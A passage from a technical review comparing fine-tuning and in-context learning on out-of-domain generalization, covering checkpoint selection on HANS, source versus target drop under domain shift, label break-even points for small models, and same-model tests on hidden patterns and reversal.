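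The Pythia results confirm the OPT results at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, where fine-tuning generalizes and in-context learning mostly does not. They can't be used to check the tie at 30 billion, because the largest Pythia model has only 12 billion parameters.

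## How checkpoint selection, more examples and the prompt change the result

The comparison depends on which checkpoint researchers score from each fine-tuning run. The HANS results above, where fine-tuning led by 8 to 12 points at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters and tied with in-context learning at 30 billion, use one selection method. With another method, fine-tuning led by 6 to 15 points at all three sizes in the same runs. The number of examples, the type of fine-tuning and the wording of the prompt also affect the comparison.

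### Three rules for choosing a checkpoint

Mosbach and colleagues compared three rules, which differ in what they assume the user has:

- **Best in-domain.** Keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the validation set of the source dataset, such as RTE. The user needs a good number of labelled examples beyond the sixteen used for training.
- **Last checkpoint.** Keep whatever the run ends with. The user needs nothing except the sixteen examples.
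- **Best out-of-domain.** Keep the checkpoint with the highest score on HANS. The user needs labelled data from the target domain, and here it was the same full test set that supplied the final score.

Domain generalization researchers call the last rule "oracle" selection. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) rejects it as a benchmarking method because it requires access to the test domain. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognizing human activities from sensor data, mainly uses in-domain selection and supplements it with oracle selection. According to *WOODS* (2022), a time-series benchmark, oracle selection allows one look at the test domain per training run. Mosbach and colleagues used a looser version, comparing checkpoints within a run by their HANS scores and keeping the best.

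### The same runs under two rules

The table shows the difference on HANS between fine-tuning and in-context learning at equal size, in percentage points, with sixteen examples:

| OPT model | RTE examples, best in-domain | RTE examples, best on HANS | MNLI examples, best in-domain | MNLI examples, best on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 350M | +1 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| 1.3B | +2 | +3 | +1 | +5 |
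| 2.7B | +3 | +11 | +1 | +4 |
| 6.7B | +12 | +15 | +9 | +12 |
| 13B | +11 | +14 | +8 | +11 |
| 30B | −2 | +6 | 0 | +10 |

The prompted models' scores are the same under both rules, so only the fine-tuned models' scores change. The largest gains are at 30 billion parameters, where the fine-tuned model gains 8 points with RTE examples and 10 with MNLI examples, reaching about 67% on HANS in both cases. The 2.7-billion-parameter model gains about as much with RTE examples, rising from near chance to about 61%. Seven of its ten runs then do at least as well on HANS as on RTE.

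Choosing by HANS score costs fine-tuning 2 to 6 points of in-domain accuracy. At 30 billion parameters, the differences on all the tests are:

| Checkpoint rule | RTE | HANS, from RTE examples | MNLI | HANS, from MNLI examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in-domain | +1 | −2 | −6 | 0 |
| Best on HANS | −2 | +6 | −10 | +10 |

So neither rule supports the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning does better at this size on both kinds of test. For RTE, both numbers are positive only if the in-domain score comes from one checkpoint and the HANS score from another. For MNLI, they would not both be positive even then.

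Results were more consistent for Pythia, where fine-tuning never trailed in-context learning on HANS under either selection rule. Its lead was 5, 7, 8, 14 and 10 points, from the smallest model to the largest, when checkpoints were selected by HANS score, and at most 8 points with in-domain selection.

Mosbach and colleagues show the results for the last checkpoint only as a chart, which is unfortunate because taking the last checkpoint is the only rule that limits fine-tuning to the same sixteen labelled examples as the prompt. Some of the final RTE checkpoints did well on HANS, while the final MNLI checkpoints usually did poorly.

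### Why in-domain accuracy is a poor guide

In-domain accuracy can stay flat while accuracy on HANS is still changing. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI. MNLI accuracy leveled off early, while HANS accuracy began to rise much later. To find out why, they removed half of the trained model's components, mainly attention heads, which relate each word of the input to the others. They repeated this with twelve different random seeds.

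All twelve reduced models stayed within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI. On HANS items such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" followed by "The actor ran", their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. Nine attention heads were present in every reduced model, including much smaller ones that failed almost completely on HANS. Four of the nine attended to words that occur in both sentences. The same nine heads also appeared in a checkpoint from just before HANS accuracy started to rise. BERT apparently learns to detect word overlap first and then adds other heads that build on it.

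An early checkpoint can therefore score nearly as well on MNLI as a late one while still relying on the shortcut, so selecting on MNLI alone does little to favor the late one. *WOODS* argues more generally that in-domain selection is biased toward correlations that models learn early in training. This is a reasonable defense of using out-of-domain data for selection. However, Bhaskar and colleagues trained BERT on a full dataset, and a run of forty updates on sixteen examples may not go through the same stages.

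Mosbach and colleagues plotted HANS accuracy throughout training for OPT runs with 128 examples. Accuracy varied considerably between data seeds and sometimes fluctuated heavily within a run. Some runs changed dramatically after about 75 updates. The runs with sixteen examples in the main comparison stopped after 40 updates, too early to show such a change.

Large differences between seeds also occur outside few-shot training. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the new classification layer and the order of the examples. Every run scored about 84% on MNLI, but the runs generalized very differently to HANS. Seeds can also affect in-domain accuracy. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 in accuracy on RTE across five seeds, a standard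 deviation of about 4.3 points. On QQP, which has far more training data, the variance was only 0.07. Most of the in-domain differences between fine-tuning and in-context learning on RTE are smaller than 4.3 points, so averaging over ten seeds was necessary.

### Whether choosing by HANS score is fair

This rule lets fine-tuning use information from the test set, but not in-context learning. A prompted model has no checkpoints, but its user could choose between sets of demonstrations. The best of the 30-billion-parameter model's ten sets of MNLI demonstrations scored 72.3% on HANS, so choosing demonstrations by HANS score would beat the fine-tuned model's average of about 67%. This comparison is unfair to fine-tuning, since choosing among ten sets uses 160 labelled examples and the best fine-tuning run could be picked too. But it shows that using the test set for selection in only one method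 can determine which method scores higher.

Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that selecting on the full test set is unrealistic, and their reply is that a much smaller set would do. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter OPT model on 128 examples with three data seeds and tracked its out-of-domain accuracy during training, once on the whole test set and once on 50 randomly chosen examples. The two measurements had a correlation of 0.99, so 50 examples were enough to tell good checkpoints from bad ones. (The text says that the training examples came from MNLI, and the caption of the chart says RTE.)

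A correlation of 0.99 is surprisingly high for only 50 examples. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, its score on 50 random items has a standard error of about 7 points. It probably helped that every checkpoint was scored on the same 50 items, so an unusually hard sample would lower all the scores together. It probably also helped that HANS is very regular. Its lexical overlap part comes from ten templates, so 50 items contain about five from each. On more varied text, 50 examples might separate checkpoints less well, particularly if the checkpoints differ by only a few points.

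Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, studied a similar problem with only ten labelled examples from the target domain. They made several versions of RoBERTa by mixing small amounts of challenge data into its training, then checked how often they could identify the better of two versions using the ten examples. Guessing would be right half the time.

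| Models compared | Test data | Better model identified |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of RoBERTa | PAWS-QQP | 88.7% |
| Versions of RoBERTa | HANS, subsequence part | 90.6% |
| Versions of RoBERTa | HANS, constituent part | 81.6% |
| RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa | HANS and PAWS-QQP together | 61.0% |

The checkpoints of one training run are more like the versions of RoBERTa, so this supports Mosbach and colleagues' reply. But the labels were essential. Ranking the models by their confidence in their own answers, which requires no labels, picked the better model only 9.2% of the time on PAWS-QQP.

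Fifty labelled examples are still three times as many as the sixteen used for training. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argue that validation examples should count toward the total, because a researcher could train on them instead. By that standard, a fine-tuned model with sixteen training examples and fifty for selection should be compared with a prompted model that gets sixty-six. HANS sentences are short, so fifty examples might well have fitted into the prompt. Mosbach and colleagues did not run this comparison. It would no longer test generalization to an unseen domain, because the prompt would contain examples from HANS.

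The results under in-domain selection are therefore better evidence of how well fine-tuning works for someone with no data from the new domain. The results under HANS selection are closer to an upper limit. They show that the runs usually passed through a checkpoint that generalized better than the one chosen by in-domain selection.

### Selecting without a held-out set

In-domain selection also uses extra labelled data, and selecting well without that data is difficult. Perez and colleagues tested this by using ADAPET to fine-tune an encoder on 32 examples. They considered sixteen combinations of stopping point and one other setting, on eight language tasks. The best combination averaged 77.2 and the average combination 73.9. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the examples and tests on the rest, picked combinations that averaged 73.0, slightly worse than choosing at random.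 A preliminary analysis suggested that reliably beating a random choice would take several thousand examples.

A more recent proposal comes from Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*. Their protocol, prequential evaluation, uses every example first as a test item and then as training data:

1. The model predicts the answer to the next example, which it has not trained on.
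2. The researcher records whether the prediction is right.
3. The example joins the training data, and the model trains for a fixed number of updates on examples seen so far.
4. The cycle repeats until the examples run out.

The average score over all predictions measures how well a given setting works, such as a learning rate or a number of updates per example. The researcher repeats the process for each setting and keeps the one with the best average. The model from that run has already trained on all the examples, so no data goes to waste. For probabilities instead of right-or-wrong scores, the method rests on the identity

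log p(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

so a good setting is one under which the model consistently finds the next example probable, given the earlier ones.

Suppose one setting gets 9 of 16 predictions right (56%) and another gets 11 (69%). The protocol selects the second, but the difference is only two examples and could easily be luck. The early predictions also lower the average, because the model has hardly been trained when it makes them.

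The results fit this concern about small samples. Bornschein and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on 23 difficult reasoning tasks. They used prequential evaluation to choose settings for each task, then compared the results with those from a single setting for all tasks, picked using the test scores. With 30 examples, prequential selection was better by 1.7 to 2.9 points, and the accuracies had a confidence interval of about ±2 points. With 150 examples, it was better by 4.4 to 9.5 points.

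Perez and colleagues had tried a closely related method called minimum description length. With 32 examples it averaged 73.4, no better than a random choice. Together, the two studies suggest that scoring examples before training on them helps with a hundred or more examples but does little with sixteen.

Prequential evaluation also measures accuracy on data from the same source as the training examples, so although it reduces the resources needed for in-domain selection, it could still favor a checkpoint that relies on word overlap. Applying it to HANS examples would mean training on them.

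### From 2 to 128 training examples

Mosbach and colleagues also varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 2 to 128. For the smallest OPT models, more examples raised in-domain accuracy but left HANS accuracy low. For the larger models, HANS accuracy rose too, whether checkpoints were selected by in-domain or HANS performance. Pythia models also improved a lot on both kinds of test.

This is the opposite of the earlier RoBERTa-large result, in which few-shot fine-tuning on more MNLI pairs reduced the model's accuracy on HANS. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the difference to RoBERTa-large's small size. Another possible reason is that RoBERTa-large was well above chance on HANS before any training, so its accuracy had further to fall, while most of the prompted OPT models were at chance.

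Increasing the number of examples beyond 32 also increased the number of training updates. With a batch size of 32 and forty passes over the data, 16 or 32 examples give 40 updates, 64 give 80, and 128 give 160. The runs with 128 examples therefore trained for four times as many updates as those in the main comparison, and some of them changed sharply after update 75. Mosbach and colleagues did not separate the two effects, so the gains could come from the extra examples, the extra updates or both.

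The Gemma-2 experiments show how the number of examples can reverse a size-matched comparison, though only in domain. These are average accuracies over the 23 tasks, with about 150 examples in the larger setting:

| Gemma-2 model | In-context, 30 examples | Fine-tuned, 30 examples | Difference | In-context, ~150 examples | Fine-tuned, ~150 examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 37.2% | 27.3% | −10 | 37.6% | 50.7% | +13 |
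| 9B | 57.1% | 52.8% | −4 | 56.6% | 69.7% | +13 |
| 27B | 64.6% | 62.6% | −2 | 64.2% | 72.6% | +8 |

The in-context scores are for the best of several numbers of demonstrations, so they may be slightly too high. Even so, they do not improve when more examples are available, while the fine-tuned models gain between 10 and 23 points. Bornschein and colleagues got the best averages by combining the methods, fine-tuning the model on prompts that contained demonstrations and also putting demonstrations in the prompt at test time. Using this combination, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 72.3% with 30 examples and 81.8% with about 150.

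### Vanilla fine-tuning, patterns and LoRA

The OPT results also depend on keeping the word-prediction layer. On RTE, with sixteen examples and checkpoints chosen by HANS score, Mosbach and colleagues found that pattern-based fine-tuning, which keeps that layer, did better overall than vanilla fine-tuning, as in the 2022 question-answering study. Larger models did better with both methods. Comparing in-context learning with vanilla fine-tuning would therefore have been less favorable to fine-tuning.

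Adding LoRA to pattern-based fine-tuning made little difference, so a user can keep one copy of a large model and a small set of extra weights for each task. This removes some of prompting's advantage in convenience. Bornschein and colleagues found something similar for Gemma-2 with 9 billion parameters, where LoRA scored 70.2% and full fine-tuning 69.7% with 150 examples. With 30 examples, LoRA was ahead at 59.1% against 52.8%, so training fewer weights may help when data is scarce.

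### Patterns and the number of demonstrations

A user of in-context learning has to choose the wording of the prompt and the number of demonstrations. Mosbach and colleagues tried three patterns for natural language inference:

| Pattern | Text after the premise | Label words |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | {hypothesis} ? | Yes, No |
| GPT-3 | question: {hypothesis} Yes or No? answer: | Yes, No |
| Evaluation harness | Question: {hypothesis} True or False? Answer: | True, False |

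Only the largest OPT model benefited from the two wordier patterns. All the Pythia models did poorly with the minimal pattern. With the GPT-3 pattern, larger Pythia models did better both in domain and on HANS. With the evaluation-harness pattern, they did better only in domain.

The main comparison used the GPT-3 pattern for in-context learning and the minimal pattern for fine-tuning. If both had used the minimal pattern, the 30-billion-parameter model would have done worse with in-context learning, and fine-tuning might have won at that size instead of tying. The choice of pattern therefore seems to have helped in-context learning, just as choosing checkpoints by HANS score helps fine-tuning.

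A user with only a few labelled examples can't easily find the best prompt. Perez and colleagues had language models with 82 million to 175 billion parameters answer factual questions, using five labelled examples to choose among about twelve prompts. The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones. For most model sizes, they beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. Using up to 40 examples to choose the prompt did not clearly help. On RTE and two other classification tasks, with only three or four prompts to choose from, the chosen prompts were usually still several points below the best one.

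More demonstrations did not reliably improve OPT's accuracy either when Mosbach and colleagues tried 2, 16 and 32. OPT's 2,048-token window was already too short for 32 RTE examples, so the results for 64 and 128 examples exist only for fine-tuning. The paper reports that fine-tuning benefits more from additional data, but this is partly because the prompted models could not fit more examples in their context window.

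Later models have longer context windows, but extra demonstrations do not always help them much. In one of Bornschein and colleagues' tests, the model reads a string of twenty zeros and ones and has to state at each digit whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. With 300 demonstrations in its prompt, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model got barely 2% of the sequences right, while fine-tuning reached 100% with about 100 examples. On a suite of eleven language tasks, by contrast, in-context learning often improved up to 10 or 20 demonstrations, and at 27 billion parameters it scored 82.5%, against 82.6% for fine-tuning.

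## 2023 to 2025: natural domain shifts, with sizes still unequal

After 2022, other researchers kept comparing small fine-tuned models with much larger prompted ones, and their results mostly followed the same pattern. Fine-tuned models did better on the kind of data they had trained on. Prompted models' scores dropped less on other data and were often higher there. These results help someone choosing between two available systems, but they can't show which method generalizes better, because the prompted models were at least nine times as large.

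Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, measured over 14,000 natural shifts across seven tasks. In a natural shift, the text changes in subject or origin, for example from film reviews to phone reviews, but is not designed to mislead a model. The fine-tuned models had 66 to 737 million parameters. The prompted models, which included OpenAI's GPT-4, had at least 7 billion and got four demonstrations each.

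### Source drop and target drop

The usual generalization gap mixes up two things, how badly a model copes with unfamiliar data and how hard those data are. A model that falls from 90% on film reviews to 70% on tweets may be fragile, or tweets may just be harder to classify. To separate the two, Calderon and colleagues add a second reference point, the score that the same model reaches on the new domain when its examples come from there. Their measures need three scores:

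- SS: examples from the source domain, test on the source domain
- ST: examples from the source domain, test on the target domain
- TT: examples from the target domain, test on the target domain

The source drop is SS − ST, which is the generalization gap under another name. The target drop is TT − ST. Subtracting one from the other gives

source drop = target drop + (SS − TT)

The term in brackets only compares how well the model does on each domain when it has examples from that domain, so it is positive when the target is harder, even though no shift is involved.

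Suppose a model scores 90 on domain A and 75 on domain B when its examples come from the domain being tested. It scores 70 on B with examples from A, and 80 on A with examples from B.

| Shift | SS | TT | ST | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 70 | 20 | 5 |
| B to A | 75 | 90 | 80 | −5 | 10 |

By source drop, the move from A to B is a serious failure, with a 20-point fall, and the move from B to A is a 5-point improvement. By target drop, the move from B to A is worse. Examples from B would have raised the score on B by only 5 points, so most of the 20-point fall comes from B being harder. Examples from A would have raised the score on A by 10 points, but the source drop hides this loss because A is easier.

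Both drops average 7.5 points in this table. The two averages are always equal when they cover every ordered pair of domains, because each domain's own score appears equally often as SS and as TT, so the differences in difficulty cancel. Target drop therefore adds information about single shifts and about studies that test in only one direction, as nearly all work with challenge sets does.

Target drop is also useful in practice because it measures the performance lost when no labelled examples from the new domain are available. But like the generalization gap, it is small for a model that cannot learn the task at all.

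### Fine-tuned models against GPT-4

Calderon and colleagues found that both kinds of model lose accuracy under domain shift. The table compares their best fine-tuned model with GPT-4 on two tasks. In aspect sentiment, the model identifies the opinion on each feature a text mentions, such as a phone's battery or screen.

| Task | System | In domain | Across domains | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Best fine-tuned model | 95.5 | 91.7 | 3.8 |
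| Sentiment | GPT-4, four demonstrations | 95.2 | 94.7 | 0.5 |
| Aspect sentiment | Best fine-tuned model | 74.4 | 47.2 | 27.2 |
| Aspect sentiment | GPT-4, four demonstrations | 51.0 | 47.9 | 3.1 |

On sentiment, GPT-4 was the more robust system. The two performed about equally well in-domain, but GPT-4 was 3 points ahead across domains, with about a third fewer errors.

The last column overstates GPT-4's advantage on aspect sentiment. Its drop was about a ninth of the fine-tuned model's, but the two systems scored within a point of each other across domains. GPT-4's drop was small because its in-domain score was already low, at 51.0 with four demonstrations.

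The fine-tuned model's 27 points are best interpreted as the value of labels from the right domain. The model is about 23 points better than GPT-4 with such labels and about equal to it without them. When they are unavailable, GPT-4 is the safer choice only because its accuracy depends less on where the examples come from.

Among fine-tuned models too, the stronger model often has the larger drop. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) varied model size, training length, amount of data and number of trainable weights, then plotted out-of-domain against in-domain scores. On most pairs of datasets, the points followed a straight line with a slope below 1, so models with higher in-domain scores also did better on the new data but had larger drops.

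Question answering and inference did not follow this pattern. Scores on questions that people had written to defeat a model rose slowly at first and faster after a turning point. For inference, the researchers trained models on MNLI and tested them on ANLI, whose hypotheses people also wrote to fool a model. As MNLI accuracy rose, ANLI accuracy first fell and then recovered. It stayed below 40%, and guessing among the three labels gets about 33%, so what the models learned from MNLI helped little on ANLI.

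### Do challenge sets exaggerate fragility?

Calderon and colleagues think robustness research has relied too heavily on challenge sets and on the source drop alone, and that together these make models look more fragile than they are. They found that a large source drop often reflects a move to a harder domain. Challenge sets are an extreme case because their creators choose difficult items.

The benchmark that Yuan and colleagues built, BOSS, shows how much the choice of test data matters. It has five tasks, each with one source dataset and three target datasets. To choose the targets, they fine-tuned a T5-large model on the source and gave priority to the datasets on which its score fell furthest. They also avoided datasets that resembled the source, and took no more than one from each type of text. For sentiment, the source was Amazon product reviews, and the candidates were:

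| Test data | T5-large, fine-tuned on Amazon reviews | Chosen for BOSS |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (product reviews) | 90.9 | source |
| DSC (product reviews) | 95.6 | no |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 92.7 | no |
| Yelp (reviews) | 89.3 | no |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 75.2 | yes |
| SemEval (tweets) | 49.9 | yes |
| DynaSent (partly written to fool models) | 47.4 | yes |

On the three chosen datasets the model averages 57.5, a source drop of 33 points. On the three others it averages 92.5, slightly above its score on Amazon. Part of this difference arises because DSC and IMDb contain no neutral reviews, which makes them easier. Still, the choice of datasets determines whether the same fine-tuned model looks very fragile or fully robust. Without a T5-large trained on tweets or on DynaSent, one also can't tell how much of the 33 points is target drop.

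This procedure also biases the comparison in favor of prompted models, because it picked out-of-domain datasets partly by how badly a fine-tuned model did on them and ignored how prompted models did. Yuan and colleagues ran prompted models, including LLaMA and two of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, on BOSS. They recommended fine-tuned models for in-domain data and large prompted models for out-of-domain data. Prompted models would probably have had a smaller lead, or none, on the datasets that the procedure left out.

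However, difficulty is a poor explanation for the drops on the two challenge sets in Mosbach and colleagues' study. In 2019, BERT's source drop from MNLI to the lexical overlap part of HANS was 28 points, but its target drop was about 44 points, since models trained on HANS itself reach 100%. On PAWS-QQP, Zhang and colleagues' gain from adding PAWS pairs to BERT's training data implies a target drop of roughly 52 points.

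The stronger complaint about HANS is that it's unrepresentative. Full word overlap is rare in MNLI, so a model can fail on HANS but seldom make that mistake on ordinary text. How much this matters depends on the use. Gupta and colleagues defend narrow tests, concluding that many out-of-domain datasets reveal little about robustness. Contrast sets and CheckLists, which test skills one by one, still exposed large failures that bigger models did not fix.

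### How many labels a small model needs

In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (2024, final version 2025), Pecher, Srba and Bielikova looked for the number of labelled examples a small fine-tuned model needs to overtake a large prompted one. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on anywhere from one example per class to the full dataset. The prompted models were Flan-T5, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B, LLaMA-2 13B, LLaMA-3 8B and GPT-4o mini.

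They define two break-even points. At the lower one, the fine-tuned model's average score passes the prompted model's. The stricter one takes luck into account, and requires

m_FT − s_FT > m_P + s_P

where m is the average over repeated runs, s the standard deviation, and the subscripts stand for the fine-tuned and the prompted model. Fine-tuning got 100 runs per setting, and most prompted models got 20. The table gives the number of labels that the best fine-tuned model needed to beat the best prompted one.

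| Dataset | Classes | To beat zero-shot | To beat in-context learning | To beat in-context learning, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 2 | 350 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 2 | 350 | 375 | 700 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 2 | 350 | 500 | never |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 2 | 4,250 | 5,000 | never |
| AG News (topic) | 4 | 40 | 300 | 800 |
| TREC (question type) | 6 | 30 | 250 | 600 |
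| SNIPS (intent) | 7 | 30 | 50 | never |
| DBPedia (topic) | 14 | 40 | 50 | 100 |

The paper's title and abstract give an average of 100 labels, which is optimistic because it pools weaker prompted models with stronger ones. Against the best prompted model with demonstrations, the median in this table is about 340 labels. The mean is about 1,900, raised by SST-2 and BoolQ, which need thousands.

Tasks with many classes needed the fewest training examples, possibly because their labels follow conventions, such as where a news site draws the line between business and technology. A model can learn these conventions from a few dozen examples but is unlikely to guess them. BoolQ requires reading a passage and reasoning about it, and BERT-base did worse on it than most of the other systems, even after training on the full dataset.

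"Never" doesn't always mean that fine-tuning did badly. On SNIPS, it overtook in-context learning on average after 50 labels, but the prompted models' scores varied so much with the choice of demonstrations that even 15,000 labels were not enough to meet the strict condition.

The large models may have seen some of these public datasets in pretraining, which would make them harder to beat and so raise the break-even points. But Pecher and colleagues used the prompt they had developed on Mistral-7B for all the models, which lowered the break-even points compared with using a better prompt for each.

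They also fine-tuned Flan-T5, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on prompts with label words, which they call instruction-tuning and which amounts to pattern-based fine-tuning. With only 10 labelled examples, these models scored close to what they reached with the full dataset and beat the larger prompted models. The fine-tuned models also received demonstrations at test time, as in the combination of fine-tuning and in-context learning that worked best for Gemma-2. RoBERTa and BERT needed between 40 and 20,000 labels to match them.

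All of these tests are in-domain, so in Calderon and colleagues' terms the study measures what it takes to reach TT. It doesn't measure ST, the score of a model that has labels only from another domain.

### Which system to deploy and which method generalizes better

Someone deploying a classifier is choosing between whole systems, so a fair test fixes the labels, hardware, budget and expected kind of text, and lets model sizes differ. Calderon and colleagues' results apply to users who have plenty of labels from one domain but none from the domain they care about, while Pecher and colleagues' results apply to users who can label the data they care about.

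Testing whether fine-tuning or in-context learning generalizes better requires using the same model for both. Which system to deploy is a separate question, and the two can have different answers, as they did for OPT on HANS. GPT-4's 3-point lead on sentiment is evidence only about which system to deploy. A fine-tuned GPT-4 might do better or worse than GPT-4 did with in-context learning, and a comparison with models of 737 million parameters or fewer cannot show which.

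Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, found that a model with a small set of added parameters trained on a few examples was more accurate than in-context learning with the same examples. It also needed much less compute to run, which matters for deployment.

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared two newer commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with encoders fine-tuned on full datasets. On AG News, RoBERTa scored 94.6 and the best prompted model 91.4. On IMDb, Claude led by 96.5 to 94.8, and on SST-2 it tied with BERT. At January 2026 prices, a million AG News requests cost $6 to $10 with the encoders and $276 to $1,272 with the prompted models. These costs exclude labelling and training, and the tests are again in-domain.

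A rough calculation shows how domain shift can raise the cost of labeling. Suppose a label costs 50 cents and an encoder needs 300 of them to match a prompted model, the break-even point that Pecher and colleagues found for AG News. The labels then cost $150, and the encoder saves at least $266 on its first million requests. If the company classifies text from ten sources so different that each needs its own 300 labels, the labels cost $1,500, and the encoder needs nearly six million requests to recover that.

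## 2024 to 2026: the same model on hidden patterns and deductions from new facts

Several studies since 2024 have compared both methods on the same model and found that in-context learning did better, often by a wide margin. Their tests differ from HANS, though. Some test whether the model notices a pattern that makes a problem easier, and others test whether it can draw conclusions from new facts.

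### Hidden patterns in arithmetic, code and logic

Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, wrote four kinds of problem that a model can solve either the long way or by spotting a pattern. One of the arithmetic problems is:

```
(2+3)+(-1-4+5)*(10+6+2-8)=5
```

The second bracket is zero in every problem of this kind, so a model that notices this can skip the third bracket and add up the first. The code problems contain functions that don't affect the output. The logic problems contain parts, such as "or True", that determine the answer. The relation problems list links between cities, most of them irrelevant, and ask whether city A is connected to city Z.

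Yin and colleagues used seven models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model either saw up to 32 solved problems in its prompt or trained on 1,600 of them. The table gives fine-tuning minus in-context learning, in percentage points:

| Model | Arithmetic | Code | Relations | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | +38.3 | −30.2 | −11.6 | −13.6 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | −9.0 | −26.8 | −2.7 | −0.6 |
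| Pythia-1.4B | −8.3 | −6.6 | −13.1 | −4.8 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | +26.5 | −4.5 | −14.3 | −1.8 |
| Yi-6B | +40.0 | −2.2 | −45.5 | −4.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | +21.4 | −14.8 | −19.2 | −38.1 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.1 | −10.8 | −18.4 | −19.8 |

In-context learning beat fine-tuning in all 21 comparisons on code, relations and logic, using a fiftieth as many examples. On arithmetic, fine-tuning led by 21 to 40 points on three Qwen models and on Yi-6B, although the paper mentions only slight advantages for fine-tuning, and only on Qwen models.

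One objection is that fine-tuning lasted for only one pass over the data. With batches of eight, the model received 200 updates, five times as many as in Mosbach and colleagues' main comparison, but it saw each example once instead of forty times. Yin and colleagues reply that the accuracy of Qwen1.5-1.8B leveled off after about 50 updates and had stopped improving by 100. This is weak evidence, because the learning rate fell steadily from the twentieth update on, which tends to flatten the accuracy curve even if the model has more to learn. A plateau within the first pass also doesn't show what more passes would do.

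Some of the fine-tuned scores suggest that the training went wrong. Qwen1.5-7B got 71.9% of the logic problems right with no examples and 41.7% after fine-tuning. Qwen1.5-0.5B fell from 16.6% to 2.0% on code. Such large drops on the task being trained are weak evidence about the limits of fine-tuning. The Gemma-2 experiment with strings of zeros and ones is also a counterexample, since fine-tuning learned the hidden rule perfectly and in-context learning barely learned it.

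### When the pattern stops working

Two further tests come closer to the out-of-domain question. In one, the examples still follow the pattern but the test problems do not, because the bracket that was always zero is now nonzero. HANS similarly breaks the pattern for a model that has learned to rely on word overlap. In this test, prompted models generally kept more of their accuracy than fine-tuned ones, whereas the reverse happened with the 6.7- and 13-billion-parameter OPT models on HANS.

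The other test keeps the pattern and makes the problems harder, for example with numbers up to 20 instead of 10. Yin and colleagues ran it on Qwen1.5-1.8B only:

| Task | Fine-tuned, ordinary test | Fine-tuned, harder test | In-context, ordinary test | In-context, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 89.9% | 32.1% | 63.4% | 34.5% |
| Code | 53.7% | 34.2% | 58.2% | 44.2% |
| Relations | 21.3% | 0.1% | 35.6% | 12.3% |
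| Logic | 66.3% | 0.1% | 68.1% | 24.7% |

In-context learning scored higher on all four harder tests, but its lead in arithmetic was only 2.4 points, and its own scores fell steeply. The last two rows are hard to interpret. The answer to a logic problem is either true or false, so a model that scores 0.1% is almost always giving the wrong answer or producing something that is neither. Even after training on the harder logic problems, the model scored only 12.4%, against 71.4% for in-context learning with harder demonstrations. A fault in the answer format would explain this better than a failure to generalize.

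Yin and colleagues' explanation is that demonstrations make a model switch to a different way of solving the problem, which they call circuit shift, while fine-tuning mostly strengthens the way it already has. To test this, they disrupted one component of GPT-Neo 1.3B at a time during the arithmetic task and measured how much the output changed. They then compared the six attention heads that mattered most under each method with the six that mattered most in the untouched model. One of the six was new after fine-tuning, compared with five after 32 demonstrations and two after demonstrations that contained no hidden pattern.

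That fits the theory, but it covers only one model on one task, where in-context learning was nine points ahead. Yi-6B would be a better test because fine-tuning beat in-context learning by 40 points on arithmetic in that model, so fine-tuning should have caused the larger shift.

### Training on documents or reading them

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, wrote documents of invented facts instead of using the usual pairs of inputs and labels. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the documents or put them in its prompt, then asked it questions whose answers follow from the documents but are not stated in them. Most of the facts use nonsense words so that the model could not rely on knowledge from pretraining.

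One training sentence is "femp are more dangerous than glon". The dataset has a hundred such comparisons, and each occurs ten times with different opening words, such as "Did you know that". The test for this one is a choice between two sentences:

- glon are less dangerous than femp
- glon are more dangerous than femp

The model's answer is whichever sentence it assigns the higher probability. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each word in the training sentence given the words before it, so the model gets better at producing "glon" after "femp are more dangerous than". This doesn't train it to continue a sentence that starts with "glon are". The false option also repeats the phrase "more dangerous than" from training. With in-context learning, the original sentence is in the prompt when the model compares the two options, so it only has to reverse the comparison.

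Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that reduce it, such as having the model predict hidden words, as BERT does. On four sets of reversal tests, the methods worked only when they made the model predict the item that normally comes first, which here would be "femp". Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions as separate facts.

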